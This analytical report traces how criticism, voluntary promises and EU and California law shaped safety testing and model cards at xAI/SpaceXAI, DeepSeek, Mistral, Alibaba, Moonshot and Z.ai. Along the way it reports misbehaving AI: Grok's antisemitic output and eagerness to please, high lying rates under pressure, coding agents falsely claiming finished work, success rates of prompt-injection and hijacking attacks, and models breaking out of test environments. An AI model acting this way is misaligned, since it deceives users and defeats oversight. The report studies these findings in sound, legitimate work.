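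DeepSeek has also set up an AI ethics committee to oversee the policy and carry it out. This is a weakness, because the people who decide how to test a model will also judge whether the testing was good enough. TMTPost's item mentions no level of risk at which DeepSeek would hold back a model. Stanford CRFM had looked for such a threshold a year earlier and found none.

The policy is a promise to test, and DeepSeek could publish it without running any new tests. But until December 2026, a DeepSeek model card without safety results broke no public commitment by the company. Now, if its next major model comes out with no results on cyberattacks or biological weapons, outsiders will be able to ask, without having to jailbreak the model, whether DeepSeek followed its own policy.

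## Criticism of missing safety reports at xAI and Chinese open-weight developers

Outside testers mostly reported faults in DeepSeek's and Mistral's models, but in July 2025 outsiders criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI published a model card six weeks later and has published one for most of its models since, which makes it the best candidate so far for a company that changed its routine after outside criticism. Outsiders have also tested models from three Chinese open-weight developers, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, but hardly anyone has criticized them as publicly for releasing models without safety reports.

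### What xAI's critics said

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, an older version of its chatbot had begun making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) noted that Musk and his team demonstrated the new model for an hour without mentioning this. Musk had dealt with it separately, saying that the chatbot had been "too eager to please".

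Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews AI tools on his blog, complained on 10 July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. He also relayed Ian Bicking's doubt that a changed system prompt could explain Grok's antisemitic remarks, because similar changes don't push other companies' models into racism. On that view, the remarks were a sign that xAI had been careless about safety.

Researchers at rival companies joined the criticism over the following week. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of safety reporting "reckless" and a break from the industry's best practices. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* quoted another researcher, who had hesitated to comment because they worked at a competitor but insisted that "it's not about competition".

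These critics had an interest in making xAI look bad, and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing their system cards. But xAI had not published a card, as anyone could check. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, disputed only the further suggestion that the company had done no testing.

Microsoft had less reason to exaggerate Grok 4's problems, because it was selling the model to its cloud customers. Microsoft warns on its *Grok 4* product page that it found the model less aligned than others it offers in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, but it gives no figures. The page refers buyers to xAI's model card, so Microsoft probably wrote the warning after xAI published the card, in which case the warning can't have had much to do with xAI's decision to publish it.

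### The August model card

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, reports both safeguard tests and dangerous capability tests. For the safeguard tests, xAI wrote harmful requests, translated them to make thousands of prompts in six languages, and had another model judge whether Grok 4 refused. It then repeated the requests with jailbreaks attached. Grok 4 answered 1% or less in every setting. It did worse as an agent, completing 14% of a set of malicious tasks.

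The low refusal figures probably come from a safer product than the one critics had complained about. xAI tested the version on sale in August, with a system prompt that included its refusal policy, and wrote that the policy enabled Grok 4 to refuse "far more harmful requests". According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI apparently added these instructions only in late August. If so, people who used Grok 4 in its first six weeks had weaker protection, and the card doesn't show how much weaker.

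xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards for the dangerous capability tests. The model scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts, and 47% on a test of finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, compared with 38% for experts. It solved 43% of 40 hacking puzzles. xAI also tested how often Grok 4 could manipulate another model into saying a codeword. The company did not test radiological or nuclear skills, saying that governments tightly restrict the necessary information and materials.

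xAI also drew a conclusion about danger from these scores. It called biology the area of highest concern and put filters against biological and chemical weapons requests on all its products. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral had published anything comparable.

The card makes Hendrycks's claim in July that xAI had run exactly this kind of test more believable, but doesn't confirm it, because xAI didn't say when it ran the tests. As with DeepSeek and *Nature*, the case that outsiders caused the publication is stronger than the case that they caused the testing. According to Nolan, earlier versions of Grok had also come out without published safety tests, so xAI had no habit of publishing them before the dispute. xAI's promise in Seoul was over a year old by then and had not been enough on its own to make it publish. The card mentions customers in the EU, so European rules may also have played a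 part.

xAI did not discuss the antisemitic remarks in the card. The nearest test was one of political bias. xAI asked Grok 4 paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives, and had another model judge whether the two answers differed in tone. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, Grok 4 scored 0.36.

### Later Grok releases

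xAI now trades as SpaceXAI, having become part of Musk's company SpaceX in 2026. The table compares its cards up to September 2026. The hijacking column gives the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent hijacking. The figures are for the models with reasoning switched on, where xAI tested both modes.

| Model | Released | Card dated | Hijacking | Dangerous capability tests |
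|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 2% | Biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 0% | The same areas |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 5% | The same areas, with more biology |
| Grok 4.20 | Beta before the card | 7 April 2026 | 33% | The same areas |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Not listed | Biology, chemistry, hacking |
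| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | Not listed | Biology, chemistry, hacking |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | A biosecurity score in the press |

It is also unclear whether Grok 4.3, which SpaceXAI used for comparison in its later cards, had a card of its own.

xAI was punctual at first. Willison (2025) was trying out Grok 4 Fast by 20 September, a day after the date on its card, and Longterm Wiki, which has a copy of xAI's announcements, dates Grok 4.1's release to the same day as its card. xAI then slipped. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* covered a beta that xAI was selling to developers in three versions, and by the time xAI finished the card, it could describe the model as publicly available.

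Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), six days before the date on its card. In between, Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) criticised the company for providing no safety documentation. This is poor evidence of renewed public pressure, because the site attributes its articles to "minds" that look like AI personas. The criticism probably didn't prompt the card either. The card reports about 30 tests, and a company is unlikely to start and finish that many in six days, so SpaceXAI was more likely just late in publishing it.

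### What the repeated tests found

The most convincing sign of continued testing inside xAI is that the company found a mistake in its own results. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI admitted that the refusal results in its previous cards covered only the English prompts, although it had described the test as multilingual. When it ran all six languages, Grok 4.1 with reasoning on answered 7% of the harmful requests. xAI warned that this was not directly comparable with the earlier scores, which had been close to zero. The figures it published after the July criticism therefore covered much less than it had claimed, and for three months readers could not have known this, because the prompts are private.

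According to the same card, the biology filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted knowledge, but 20% when testers used a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the text to mislead the model reading it.

xAI also kept testing when the results were bad. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), hijacking attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4, and the model completed 30% of malicious agent tasks, compared with 14%. The test settings may have differed, but a rise this large needed an explanation. xAI instead repeated a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card about how greatly its safety training improved robustness.

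Another reused sentence was wrong. xAI had written that Grok 4.1 did worse than humans on difficult questions about cloning genes, and it wrote the same about Grok 4.20, even though its own table showed Grok 4.20 scoring 67% and humans 60%. These tests are meant to show when a model passes expert level, and xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 had not. Someone reran the tests, but probably nobody checked the text against the new scores.

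The Grok 4.20 card contains substantive additions. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model and ran an automated audit, in which a program builds scenarios that pressure the model into misbehaving, using a tool based on one developed at Anthropic. In the audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when its system prompt encouraged this, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI reported the increase in the card's text, though a company interested only in appearances would probably have omitted it.

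However, later model cards left out some tests that had produced embarrassing results. The political bias score rose from 0.36 for Grok 4 to 0.79 for Grok 4 Fast, and neither of the next two cards included the test. SpaceXAI listed a test of "epistemic bias" for Grok 4.5 but not for Grok 4.6. The cards for both models omit the hijacking and malicious-agent benchmarks on which Grok 4.20 did badly, although SpaceXAI was by then selling its models mainly as agents for coding and office work.

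SpaceXAI may have dropped these tests because of the scores. It may also have dropped them while redesigning the card under new ownership, since the new format adds tests of child safety, self-harm and jailbreaks that build up over many turns. Outsiders can no longer see whether SpaceXAI fixed the hijacking problem.

### Testing without a firm limit

xAI's August 2025 safety framework required a model's lying rate to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says in a neutral setting. The LessWrong post called thresholds like this "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety.

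xAI apparently broke the limit anyway within a month. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied in 47% of cases with reasoning on and 63% with it off. Adding an instruction to be truthful brought the second figure down to 54%, still over the limit. xAI printed these numbers without mentioning the limit and recommended that developers who need a truthful model keep reasoning on. At the end of September, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported a breach involving another model. The tests were being repeated, in other words, but a bad score did not stop a release.

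xAI's interpretation of its scores also changed over time. In August 2025, it treated 60% on the virology test as grounds for serious concern. A year later, in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the new model scored 67% and the company described its dual-use knowledge as below its safety thresholds, with limited benefit to someone already trained. The comparison is rough, because the earlier test left out questions with images. The company may have had good reasons for becoming less worried, but it didn't state the threshold in the card, so readers can't judge how close Grok 4.6 came.

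In April 2026, xAI dismissed the extra hacking risk from Grok 4.20 because the model did not exceed the current frontier. In July, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 reproduced known software vulnerabilities more often than the rivals in its chart, 80% of the time against 74% for GPT-5.5. The April argument no longer applied by that measure, and SpaceXAI relied instead on the model's refusal of most clearly harmful requests.

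The July chart was also misleading. SpaceXAI gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero because the model had refused every task, though a footnote explained this. The August card used results from tests that rivals had run themselves without safeguards, and Opus 4.8 scored 78%, almost the same as Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI had also asked Grok 4.5 its weapons-knowledge questions with safeguards on, so a refusal would have looked like ignorance. It ran the equivalent tests on Grok 4.6 without safeguards.

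The August card is better in other ways. SpaceXAI gave unnamed outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and said they had corroborated its hacking results. Five days after publishing the card, SpaceXAI corrected four sets of results and listed the changes. The card still covered radiological and nuclear weapons only with a refusal test, so a year after Grok 4 the company had published no capability test in that area.

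Less information is available about Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promises the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) reported the company's claim that the model blocked 96.7% of harmful hacking requests on a new version of SpaceXAI's own test. Grok 4.6 had complied with 6.9% of such requests on the old version, so the difference might reflect an improvement or different questions.

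xAI's record meets the standard for lasting internal testing better than that of DeepSeek or Mistral. It tested at least five models after Grok 4 for both refusals and dangerous capabilities, and no comparable public dispute preceded each card. The criticism of July 2025 can take only part of the credit. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, so the 2026 cards have an obvious legal explanation. The Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast cards are better evidence for the effect of criticism, because xAI published both before the governor signed that law.

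### Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers, including six from Alibaba but none from Moonshot or Z.ai. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sorted the results into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for routine release with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means that development or release should stop.

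No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks as well. A yellow result is awkward for a company that releases its weights, as Alibaba does with many of its models, because the company can no longer control how they are deployed. The laboratory didn't make this point against Alibaba or anyone else. It described the risks as common to the industry and called for collective action, rather than accusing a named competitor of recklessness.

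It is unclear whether Alibaba replied. The Future of Life Institute found no published dangerous capability tests for Qwen 3.5 Max by June 2026, almost a year after the Shanghai results. Those results may have led Alibaba to test privately.

CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking contained even less criticism for the company to answer. Moonshot released the model on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. The main finding was that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. On Cybench, it solved no more of the hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. On another hacking benchmark, which involves exploiting known flaws, it solved about 51% of the tasks, compared with 37% for V3.1 and 66% for GPT-5.

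Once again, the US government presented hacking scores as a measure of progress rather than danger. CAISI ran no refusal or jailbreak tests, so it reported no weakness that Moonshot could have fixed with better training or a filter. Its one criticism was about censorship. The model repeated about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, and Moonshot has no more freedom than DeepSeek to change this. CAISI also noted that few people had adopted the model, which had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had after a month, so Moonshot faced little pressure from customers either.

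It is unclear whether Moonshot replied, whether its next technical report contained safety tests, or whether anyone has published an independent safety study of later Kimi models. SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with the newer Kimi K3 on coding and office work, but left K3 out of its hacking comparisons.

Z.ai has had more outside attention. CAISI's comparatively good results for GLM-5.2 on jailbreaks and hijacking suggest that the company had done some work on safeguards. For its Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI also tested whether GLM-5.2 falsely claims to have finished work when used as a coding agent. GLM-5.2 scored 38%, Opus 4.8 59% and Grok 4.5 84%, where a higher score means fewer false claims. SpaceXAI designed the test and came first, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. Still, such false claims mostly harm customers, so Z.ai would have a commercial reason to look into them, though it is unclear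 whether it did.

### Did it help that xAI's critics were close to home?

xAI and its critics shared a language, a press and a labour market. Marks and others posted their complaints on X, which belongs to Musk, and reporters picked them up within days. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company says that it actively hires safety researchers and engages with their wider community. A researcher weighing a job offer from xAI would probably care that colleagues elsewhere had called it reckless. This is a plausible reason for peer criticism to work better on xAI than on Moonshot, but there is no evidence that recruitment influenced xAI's decision to publish.

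xAI's adviser, Hendrycks, may have mattered more than its critics. He is a co-author of the virology test, of MASK and of the malicious-agent benchmark that xAI used, and he was advising the company before the criticism began. If he was right that xAI had already run such tests, it could satisfy its critics largely by writing up the results. Most of the tests are public, and the Shanghai laboratory ran some of its evaluations with British government software that xAI also used. Alibaba and Moonshot could therefore have used the same tests, but they may have lacked someone inside with a reason to insist on it.

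The two groups also faced different pressures. xAI had just been through a scandal over antisemitism, had signed a promise in Seoul that its critics could quote, and ran its models on its own servers, where it could add filters immediately. The Chinese companies faced a technical report about 18 models and a government evaluation concerned with national competition. These cases don't show how Alibaba would have reacted if respected Chinese researchers had publicly asked where its safety report was.

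The replies to the Future of Life Institute's survey don't split by language or geography either, since Z.ai answered it and xAI did not. Mistral published no dangerous capability tests for Large 3 even after English-language reporters criticised its models in 2023 and 2025, so being easy for critics to reach is evidently not enough to make a developer publish them.

Some outside scrutiny has come from non-American groups. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework behind the Shanghai tests with the laboratory, later assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro for severe risks, and DeepSeek paid for the work. The assessment was not public criticism, but it won more cooperation from a Chinese developer than the published complaints of American companies had.

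## Laws and earlier promises as other causes of testing

Before outsiders published most of the findings about their models, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI had each signed a promise to check those models for severe risks. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced models to assess such risks, and a California law with similar aims took effect in January 2026. A company that tests a model after outside criticism may therefore be obeying a law or keeping an earlier promise rather than responding to its critics.

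### The Seoul and Chinese promises

On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The 16 included Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. More organisations joined in February 2025, including the Chinese developer 01.ai and the American companies Magic and Nvidia, according to MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation.

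DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed a Chinese equivalent of the Seoul commitments in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared the two in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (January 2025). He wrote that both groups promised to attack their own models to look for severe threats, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal safety structures. The Seoul signatories also agreed to set red lines (levels of danger that a model should not reach) and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese signatories promised more on data security and on safety measures for open-source models, which are DeepSeek's main product. Alibaba also signed the Chinese commitments, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI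 laws and policies. Zhipu probably signed both sets, since Singer counted 16 newcomers among the 17 Chinese signatories.

The Chinese promise is voluntary but carries some weight. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and Singer pointed out that earlier recommendations from the same industry alliance became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

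Neither promise explains when companies published their tests. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after signing, with no safety results. It published some in *Nature* the following September, but none with V3.2 in December. The promise applied on all three dates, so it can't explain why DeepSeek published results only in September, but the involvement of *Nature*'s referees can.

The promises may better explain testing that companies kept private. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an undated document that Stanford's researchers were quoting by December 2025, DeepSeek claimed to have internal risk management systems, safety assessments and red teaming. It had promised roughly the same things a year before, but the wording could fit almost any company, and DeepSeek gave no results.

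In July 2025, the think tank and several partners presented an expanded version of the Chinese promise that also covered preventing frontier risks. According to the Chinese security news site Secrss, the think tank planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing whether they were keeping the promise. The expanded promise may therefore be another reason for the private frontier-risk evaluation that newspapers reported two months later.

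### Who signed the EU code

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every developer that offers one in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, and most must also document the model. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of very severe harm.

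The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a full signatory and xAI as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. It does not list DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this does not exempt them from the Act, because companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

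The AI Act's code of practice makes it less clear that criticism led xAI to publish the Grok 4 card. The Commission named xAI among the code's first signatories on 1 August 2025, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). xAI published the card on 20 August, after both the July criticism and the start of a legal duty it had just agreed to meet.

Mistral signed more of the code than xAI did, and it had also signed the Seoul commitments. Yet by June 2026 it had published neither a safety framework nor dangerous capability tests of Large 3. Signing evidently doesn't make a company publish its tests, so the criticism is the more likely reason that xAI published Grok 4's. The comparison is imperfect because the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and Mistral's may not have qualified.

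Mistral may also be doing work for the regulator that outsiders can't see. Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories give regulators much of their documentation only on request, and the regulators must keep it confidential. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who led that chapter, wrote only that signatories are "encouraged to consider" making information public. The European Commission has said that its AI Office, which enforces these rules, received information from developers and discussed their risk assessments with them throughout the first year. Public documents are therefore an even poorer guide to testing in Europe than they would be without the law.

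### DeepSeek's V4 card and the EU form

The transparency chapter includes a form on which companies can record everything the Act requires them to document about a model. DeepSeek's V4 model card of April 2026, which contains no safety tests, follows this form closely.

| Section of the EU form | What the V4 card includes | What the V4 card leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model name, release date, models it builds on | Proof of authenticity, EU release date |
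| Model properties | Architecture, modalities, context length, total size | Separate row for design specifications |
| Methods of distribution and licences | Distribution channels, licence | List of additional assets, such as training code |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, means of integration, required hardware and software | Types of AI system the model can be built into |
| Training process | No such section | Training steps, reasons for design choices |
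| Training, testing and validation data | A passage on data sources and personal information | Amount of data, checks for illegal content and bias |
| Computation and energy | No such section | All figures |

Of the 15 rows in the card's tables, 12 have exactly the same labels as rows in the form, in the same order. The other three are close equivalents, in which DeepSeek shortened "Legal name for the model provider" to "Model Provider", merged the rows for input and output types, and gave the context length where the form has a maximum input size. Companies filling in the form are supposed to write "N/A" if a model is not based on an earlier one, or if hardware requirements don't apply because the model runs as an online service. DeepSeek wrote "N/A" in both places.

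A second card, for V3.2, makes coincidence even less likely. DeepSeek (2026) dated it 17 April, a week before V4 came out, and used the form's full label for the provider. The card's "updated" date is 6 January, oddly earlier than its publication date, so DeepSeek was probably filling in the form by early January, five months after the EU duties began.

The rows that DeepSeek left out also fit this explanation. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each row for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", which are businesses that build the model into their own products. Companies should give downstream providers their information without being asked, and give regulators theirs on request. DeepSeek filled in almost all the rows for downstream providers and left out nearly all of those only for regulators, such as the training steps, the amount of data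 and the energy used. The row on screening for illegal content, including child abuse images, is also only for regulators, which would explain why the card lacks DeepSeek's older description of its filters.

The form has no row for safety tests, so their absence from the V4 card is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's priorities than it would be if the company had designed the card. The card is also not evidence that DeepSeek responded to criticism, because KELA, Cisco and CAISI had complained about jailbreaks, and none had asked which software DeepSeek's models require.

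It is less clear why DeepSeek filled in the form at all. V4 has an open-source licence. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, noted that developers that release models under such a licence are exempt from the documentation duty. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), so DeepSeek may have expected V4 to fall into that class. In that case it also owed the AI Office an assessment of severe risks, and it published none for another seven months. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have published the card to qualify for the exemption, which the Act gives only to developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and information on its use. Or European customers may have asked for it.

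### Enforcement and DeepSeek's change in late 2026

DeepSeek had not always accepted that EU law applied to it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes how Italy's privacy regulator asked the company on 28 January 2025 how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the country's app stores and was not subject to EU privacy law. The regulator found that Italians could still use DeepSeek's website and banned the company from processing their data. The ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek had no EU representative, which privacy law requires, until late May 2025.

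In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek cooperated with the privacy regulator and restored its service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, which made it credible that refusing to cooperate would have consequences. These cases concern personal data rather than model safety, but they suggest that DeepSeek's response to a regulator depends on the consequences that regulator can impose.

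The Commission could do very little about general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. A developer that ignores a request for information can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

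The AI Office sent its first requests within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because Mätzler's company represents AI developers and watched the process from the inside. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek was one.

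Over the next few months, DeepSeek acted as one would expect of a company preparing for such questions. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, probably in August or early September, when the AI Office was asking developers about independent evaluations. The assessment's title includes "systemic risk", a term used in the AI Act.

The policy that DeepSeek summarised in December also suggests that regulation influenced the company. It covers four kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to loss of control. Help Net Security reported that the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address all four, along with radiological and nuclear incidents and threats to fundamental rights. DeepSeek's critics had mostly written about jailbreaks and misbehaving agents, so a company responding only to them would probably not have produced a list so close to the Commission's. The expanded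 Chinese promise could also have contributed, since it covers frontier risks too.

### California's law and the later Grok cards

California's SB 53 requires more publication than the EU code, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is unclear whether DeepSeek or Mistral meets both conditions.

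SB 53 could explain which tests remain in xAI's later cards. The company kept the tests of biology, chemistry and hacking, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and dropped those of political bias and agent hijacking, which are further from the law's purpose. If xAI were publishing mainly to satisfy critics, it would have had more reason to keep the bias test, given the scandal over Grok's antisemitic remarks.

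The law can't explain everything in the cards. The Grok 4.1 card came out before the law took effect, and later cards include tests of child safety and self-harm, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The six-day delay in publishing the Grok 4.5 card is also hard to reconcile with a duty to publish at deployment, unless the company had published the required summary elsewhere.

### Findings and duties in order

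The table covers the main changes at the three companies. A change counts as following a finding or duty if the finding or duty came first and dealt with the same subject, whether or not it caused the change.

| Change | Earlier finding | Earlier duty or promise | Came after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral adds a warning to Mistral 7B's page, 2023 | Röttger's list of harmful answers | None known | Finding |
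| Mistral tests models for child safety, April 2024 to April 2025 | None known on this subject | Promise under Thorn's initiative, 2024 | Promise |
| xAI changes Grok 4's prompts, July 2025 | Reports of Grok searching for Musk's opinions | None known | Finding |
| xAI publishes the Grok 4 card, August 2025 | Criticism of the missing card, July 2025 | Seoul promise, 2024; EU duties, August 2025 | Both |
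| DeepSeek publishes safety tests of R1, September 2025 | Jailbreak reports; referees' comments | Chinese promise, December 2024 | Both |
| xAI publishes cards for later Grok models, from September 2025 | No new dispute of similar size | EU duties; SB 53 from January 2026 | Duty |
| Mistral replaces its filter, about March 2026 | Enkrypt's report, May 2025 | EU duties, August 2025 | Both |
| DeepSeek publishes cards for V3.2 and V4, April 2026 | None on documentation of this kind | EU duties, August 2025 | Duty |
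| DeepSeek publishes an outside assessment and a risk policy, November and December 2026 | FAR.AI's report, May 2026; Fangcun's tests, October 2026 | EU enforcement, August 2026 | Both |

The two changes that followed only a finding were quick and took few resources, and each concerned a single model. Nearly all the testing and documentation that companies repeated was required by law or promised earlier. Timing partly explains this, because there were hardly any legal duties before 2025 and few companies in the table had been publishing long enough to repeat anything.

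When a change followed both outside findings and a law or earlier promise, its details are better evidence of its cause than its timing. DeepSeek's R1 tests suited the readers of a scientific paper and the critics who had published jailbreaks, while its 2026 policy uses the vocabulary of EU law. The details of Mistral's new filter don't favour either cause.

### Findings that work through the law

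Outside findings may also lead regulators to use their legal powers. *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of a Heise news report by the German trade publication etailment, linked the Commission's information requests to security incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. The incidents it described involved OpenAI's models. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. If the incidents did prompt the requests, a fault at one company led the regulator to question other, uninvolved companies. The AI Office would probably have sent some requests anyway, because it had just gained the power to do so, and the questions about training data were unrelated to the incidents.

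A scandal over Grok probably also made it easier to tighten EU law. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X, Musk's social network, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material made with Grok appeared there. The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

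The ban also applies to Mistral, whose models, Enkrypt had found, would produce text about the sexual exploitation of children. It may not cover everything Enkrypt objected to, because advice on grooming a child may not count as abuse material. But the threat of a fine gives Mistral a stronger reason than Enkrypt's press release did to start screening its models' answers, as it promised in 2024.

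Outsiders can now also take some findings to the regulator. Under the AI Act, a business that builds a general-purpose model into its own product can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules, and Mondaq's account suggests that a well-supported complaint could lead to an inquiry. In 2025, Mistral could answer Enkrypt's report with a statement to journalists. If a customer filed a complaint with similar evidence about a systemic-risk model today, the AI Office could demand documents or run its own tests on the model. Such a law could make a company act on a finding it would otherwise have ignored, but the finding would still be part of the cause.

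EU law only pushes companies to test their models if they want to sell in Europe. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's market share has stayed low in the West but reached 89% in China and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek would therefore lose little by giving up its European customers, but it filled in the EU's form anyway.
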